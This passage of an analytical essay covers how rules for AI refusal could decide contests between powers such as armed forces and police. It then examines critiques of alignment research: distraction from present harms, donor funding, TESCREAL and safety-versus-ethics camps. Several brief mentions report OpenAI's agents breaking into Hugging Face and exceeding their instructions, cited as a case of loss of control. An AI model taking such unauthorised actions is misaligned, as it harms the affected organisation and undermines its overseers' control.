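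A system that never refuses has the same problem, because it gives that power to its owner instead. This matters little when the owner wants help with a letter, but a great deal when the owner commands an army or a police force, because the people these are used against cannot leave as customers can.

The power to decide what AI systems refuse is narrower than the power to command them. Someone who writes a rule against helping with coups cannot use the rule to start one. But when two sides compete, a refusal can decide the winner. Suppose a president and a parliament accuse each other of breaking the constitution, and both order AI-controlled troops to secure the capital. If the troops obey one side and refuse the other, whoever defined which orders are illegitimate has in effect chosen the government. If they refuse both, the side with more human soldiers gains an advantage.

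Copies of a model are also more likely than soldiers to all obey the same order. Suppose 1,000 soldiers decide independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of refusing to join a coup. The chance that 400 or more obey is practically zero. If a single model controls 1,000 vehicles and has the same 70 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 1,000 obey. Real soldiers influence one another, so they offer less protection than this suggests. But one badly written rule, or one secret change in training, can affect every copy of a model. An army could reduce this risk by using several models from different makers, though its units might then disagree about an order during a battle.

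A rule that AI-controlled troops must never stop an elected legislature from meeting is easy to understand, and outsiders can test whether a model follows it. An instruction to judge whether power is legitimate covers more cases, including a leader who changes the law and then acts within it, but it leaves much more to the judgment of the model and the people who trained it. For military and police systems, narrow rules seem safer as a minimum. A legislature could write them in public, courts could interpret them, and independent auditors could look for undisclosed rules. If any change needed the consent of several bodies, neither the supplier nor the commander could make it alone.

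A ruling party that controlled the legislature and the courts could still change the rules to allow an order before giving it, but it would find it harder to change its soldiers' consciences. That is a reason to keep enough people in the armed forces and police for their refusal to matter, even after machines can do the work as well.

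## Whose interests alignment research serves

Many of the people who would write rules about when AI should refuse an order are employed by AI companies or depend on donors who made their money in technology. Critics have therefore applied the methods of sociology to alignment research itself. They charge that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, that it flatters and protects the companies that pay for the research, and that the research grew out of movements whose beliefs discredit its aims. Any of these charges could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

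### Extinction and present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers this demand. The present risks include hiring software that rejects women and face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, argue that speculation about the worst outcomes makes it harder to regulate such harms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that when artificial general intelligence (AGI) seems inevitable, governments have "an excuse to sit on their hands".

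Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about its immediate dangers, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

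The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
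|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their effect on concern about those harms would be negative. The only negative estimate is for the rating of impact in the second experiment. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The abstract's statement that existential headlines did not diminish worries about immediate harms is slightly firmer than these mixed results. Still, the results count against the idea that each person has a fixed amount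 of worry.

The experiments provide much less evidence about distraction in institutions. A participant could rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings cannot give nine to each. A newspaper story about extinction also takes the place of another story, whereas the control group read nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle its effect on funding, expertise and regulation.

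Governments have a mixed record. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 because he thought it held back American AI, so in this case enthusiasm for the technology, rather than fear of it, led him to remove protections against present harms.

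Definitions of safety may distract from lesser harms more than headlines do. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that if an organisation defines safety as preventing catastrophes, research on lesser harms automatically becomes a lower priority, and the organisation has no reason to consult people who understand those harms. A safety institute with this definition and ten posts to fill would hire nobody to study wrongful arrests, even if all its staff thought wrongful arrests were terrible.

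Campaigners have a reason to talk about present harms, even if they fear something else more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained action.

### Who pays for the research

A few donors provide most of the charitable money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million and expected to give $350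 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 but expected to give $250 million in 2026.

Governments also fund alignment research, often alongside companies. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund whose backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million.

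*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. One reader objected that this count included Google DeepMind's staff but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so the real total is higher and companies employ a larger share of it. The field is small either way. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

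The money also connects watchdogs to the companies they watch. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An investigator who found something bad enough to stop a listing could therefore reduce the money available to fund investigators. This is a conflict of interest, though it does not show that Redwood softened its findings.

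*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* explains how donors could shape research without giving orders. People who made their money at Anthropic will tend to fund work compatible with its continued operation, such as tests of its models, and pass over groups that want the company to stop. Suppose 50 researchers do compatible work and 50 argue for stopping, and donors fund 30 of the first group but only five of the second. Most of the funded researchers then do compatible work, although nobody has changed their mind. Marx and Engels thought ruling ideas spread in a similar way, without anyone having to lie.

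### When safety pays and when it costs

AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares warnings of extinction to the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. It argues that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop in 2013 to block plans for a high-speed railway in California, and that AI companies similarly talk about imaginary dangers so that governments will leave their real products alone.

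Alignment research has helped companies sell products. RLHF began partly as safety research. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a small model trained with it to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later that year, and the product would have been much less useful without it.

On the other hand, OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic lost its military business because it would not drop two limits on Claude's use. A sceptic can reply that both companies acted to gain a reputation for caution. That may be partly true, but if safety work that makes money and safety work that loses it are both taken as proof that safety serves profit, no evidence could count against that claim.

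Some cases are hard to classify. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. By the time the company released the full model that November, the decision had brought it a lot of publicity with little loss.

Laws are a better test, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes such as mass deaths. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic cautiously favoured it after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. If talk of catastrophe protected the industry, its leading companies should have welcomed the bill, so the opposition counts against the idea that companies want governments to act on fears of catastrophe.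 It fits better with safety-washing, the term *What Is AI Safety?* uses for developers talking about safety while resisting effective regulation. OpenAI has since asked Congress for binding rules, though these would also bind its rivals.

The companies benefit from intent alignment, but so do other people, such as borrowers who need a bank's lending software to ignore race. A greater worry is that the pattern of funding discourages other work, such as research into whether a company should build a system at all.

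### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on discrimination by AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres looked beyond profit for the industry's motives. Their 2024 paper, which has its own page at DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, coined an acronym for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, an optimistic and largely libertarian branch of transhumanism
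- singularitarianism, which expects superintelligent machines to transform the world
- modern cosmism, which hopes people will merge with machines and spread through space
- rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future

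Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes how Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading AGI advocates, collected investigative reporting on money and connections between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They distinguish the eugenics that Francis Galton began, which tried to control who had children, from a second wave in the 1990s, which hoped to improve people through genetic engineering. They argue that the seven TESCREAL movements all descend from Galton's eugenics through transhumanism and share many members. They also argue that the movements mix utopian and apocalyptic beliefs, hold discriminatory attitudes that include an obsession with IQ, and have great influence through billionaires' money.

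Torres, who spent ten years in the movements and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that two of DeepMind's three founders had a long history in them. This is fairly good evidence that the movements influenced the industry. Torres thinks the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for AI companies. A Marxist could accept this account of why people founded DeepMind but answer that Google bought it in 2014 to make money.

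The paper is a weaker guide to what people in the field believe now. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many employees of AI companies reject these ideas or don't know how close they are to them. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Torres replies that even those most afraid of AGI want it eventually. But the disagreement over what to do now matters more to a government deciding whether to allow the next model.

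### What origins can prove

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring. Similarly, Galton developed both statistical regression and eugenics, and researchers now use regression to show that software discriminates.

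The fear of losing control of machines is also older than most of the seven movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine". Wiener had also warned the president of the American car workers' union, in a 1949 letter, that automation would cause mass unemployment.

Gebru and Torres's best argument is that nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list all its uses. Engineers can test a program that diagnoses a disease because they know what it is for. The argument is equally strong no matter who came up with the idea of AGI.

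Where a claim comes from matters more when people have to take someone's word for it. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, whoever wrote it. But a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent is mostly reporting a judgment, so it is reasonable to ask where the forecaster learned to make such judgments and who rewards them for that answer.

The origins of a field can also be evidence of which questions people in it never asked. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits members and produces knowledge, examining its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Their study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund, which closed after his exchange went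 bankrupt.

They describe a typical path into the field, in which a student reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a campus group, joins online debates about AI and the future of humanity, and takes a job building language models. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers site connected with effective altruism, recommended AI safety as important, tractable and neglected. She also says that members post much of their research on forums without peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual world, these researchers escaped academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths.

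Ahmed found most of the people interviewed very earnest, but sincere people can overlook the same things. Many had studied computer science, mathematics, statistics or physics. They tended to assume that companies would keep spreading AI everywhere, and they seldom asked which tasks do not need it. Torres finds almost nothing in the TESCREAL literature about futures that Muslims, indigenous peoples or disabled people might want. The survey of 94 alignment papers fits this pattern, since most of the papers did not name the group whose values they meant.

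A gap in the research is a good reason to study the missing question, but it doesn't show what the answer is. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk have also begun to fill some gaps by writing about AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence. Ahmed and colleagues did not study other communities in depth, so their work cannot show that AI safety is more closed than a field like economics. Somebody posted their abstract on LessWrong, a forum popular with the community they studied, and the only comments were about its readability and layout.

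### Two camps

Critics and defenders often write as if there were a "safety" camp that fears for the future and an "ethics" camp that cares about the present. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for these camps in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of safety and ethics keywords to classify the papers, then classified authors by their papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within a camp, but that 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had keywords from both lists in their work.

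The 83.1 per cent seems to overlook these mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with each other, and ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. Suppose 882 collaborations join two safety researchers, 682 join two ethics researchers and 318 join one of each:

- safety: 882 / (882 + 318) = 73.5 per cent
- ethics: 682 / (682 + 318) = 68.2 per cent
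- overall: (882 + 682) / (882 + 682 + 318) = 83.1 per cent

This reproduces all three published figures without any collaborations involving mixed authors. The calculation therefore appears to have either left mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side, and both choices hide about half of the network. The 51 per cent figure is also weak, because a single keyword from the other list makes an author mixed. The sample also omits the forums where much safety research appears. The camps do exist as groups of colleagues, but a researcher's camp is a poor guide to what that researcher cares about.

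Survey results do not divide neatly between the two camps either, because both have reason to worry about the risks that experts choose most often. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent).

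Events have made safety and ethics research even harder to separate. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small instance of loss of control, a risk that critics in 2023 and 2024 commonly called speculative. Hugging Face needed to know why the agents exceeded their instructions, who was harmed, and who was accountable. A safety researcher would ask the first question, and an ethics researcher would ask the other two.

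The AI ethics and AI safety camps still compete for money and attention, so calling the split a caricature does not settle what to fund. But Ahmed, whose work critics of AI safety often cite, told Overthink that setting the two against each other had never made sense.

### The critics' own interests

Critics also have careers, funders and allies. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while MIT Technology Review (2020) quotes a description of the affair as "an act of retaliation". She then founded DAIR, a research institute to which the Ford Foundation awarded $1.1 million in 2023. Her criticism of the industry led to the loss of her job and later helped her attract funding. These interests do not make her arguments wrong, just as a salary from Anthropic does not make a paper on alignment wrong.

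The papers on TESCREAL and on the culture of AI safety appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that she had looked for work on power that had not found a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from naming power. Reviewers can be timid about criticising their own field, but they also reject weak papers. Review by sympathetic colleagues risks letting weak papers through, whether in this special issue or on an AI safety forum.

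In 2023 two AI executives, Nick Clegg of Meta and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, joined the critics in warning that talk of distant dangers could crowd out more immediate problems. Meta later opposed California's bill on catastrophic harm. Although an AI company may gain from the belief that its product is terrifyingly powerful, another benefits when people dismiss catastrophes as science fiction.

The two sides have very unequal resources. DAIR's $1.1 million from the Ford Foundation was meant to last two years, while Coefficient Giving gave about that much to AI safety every day in 2025. A bias funded on this scale can affect what a whole field studies, but a critic's bias is more likely to affect a few papers.

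When Ahmed presented the research at Princeton, the psychologist Molly Crockett asked whether the AI safety community disclosed its funding, as scientists do when a tobacco company pays for a study. Ahmed told Hendrix that some forum members instead advise one another to play down links to effective altruism. Journals and forums could require authors on every side to disclose their funders, employers and any shares they own. Disclosing shares is especially important when a company is about to go public, because a researcher who reports that the company's safeguards are effective may gain far more from the share price than from a grant.
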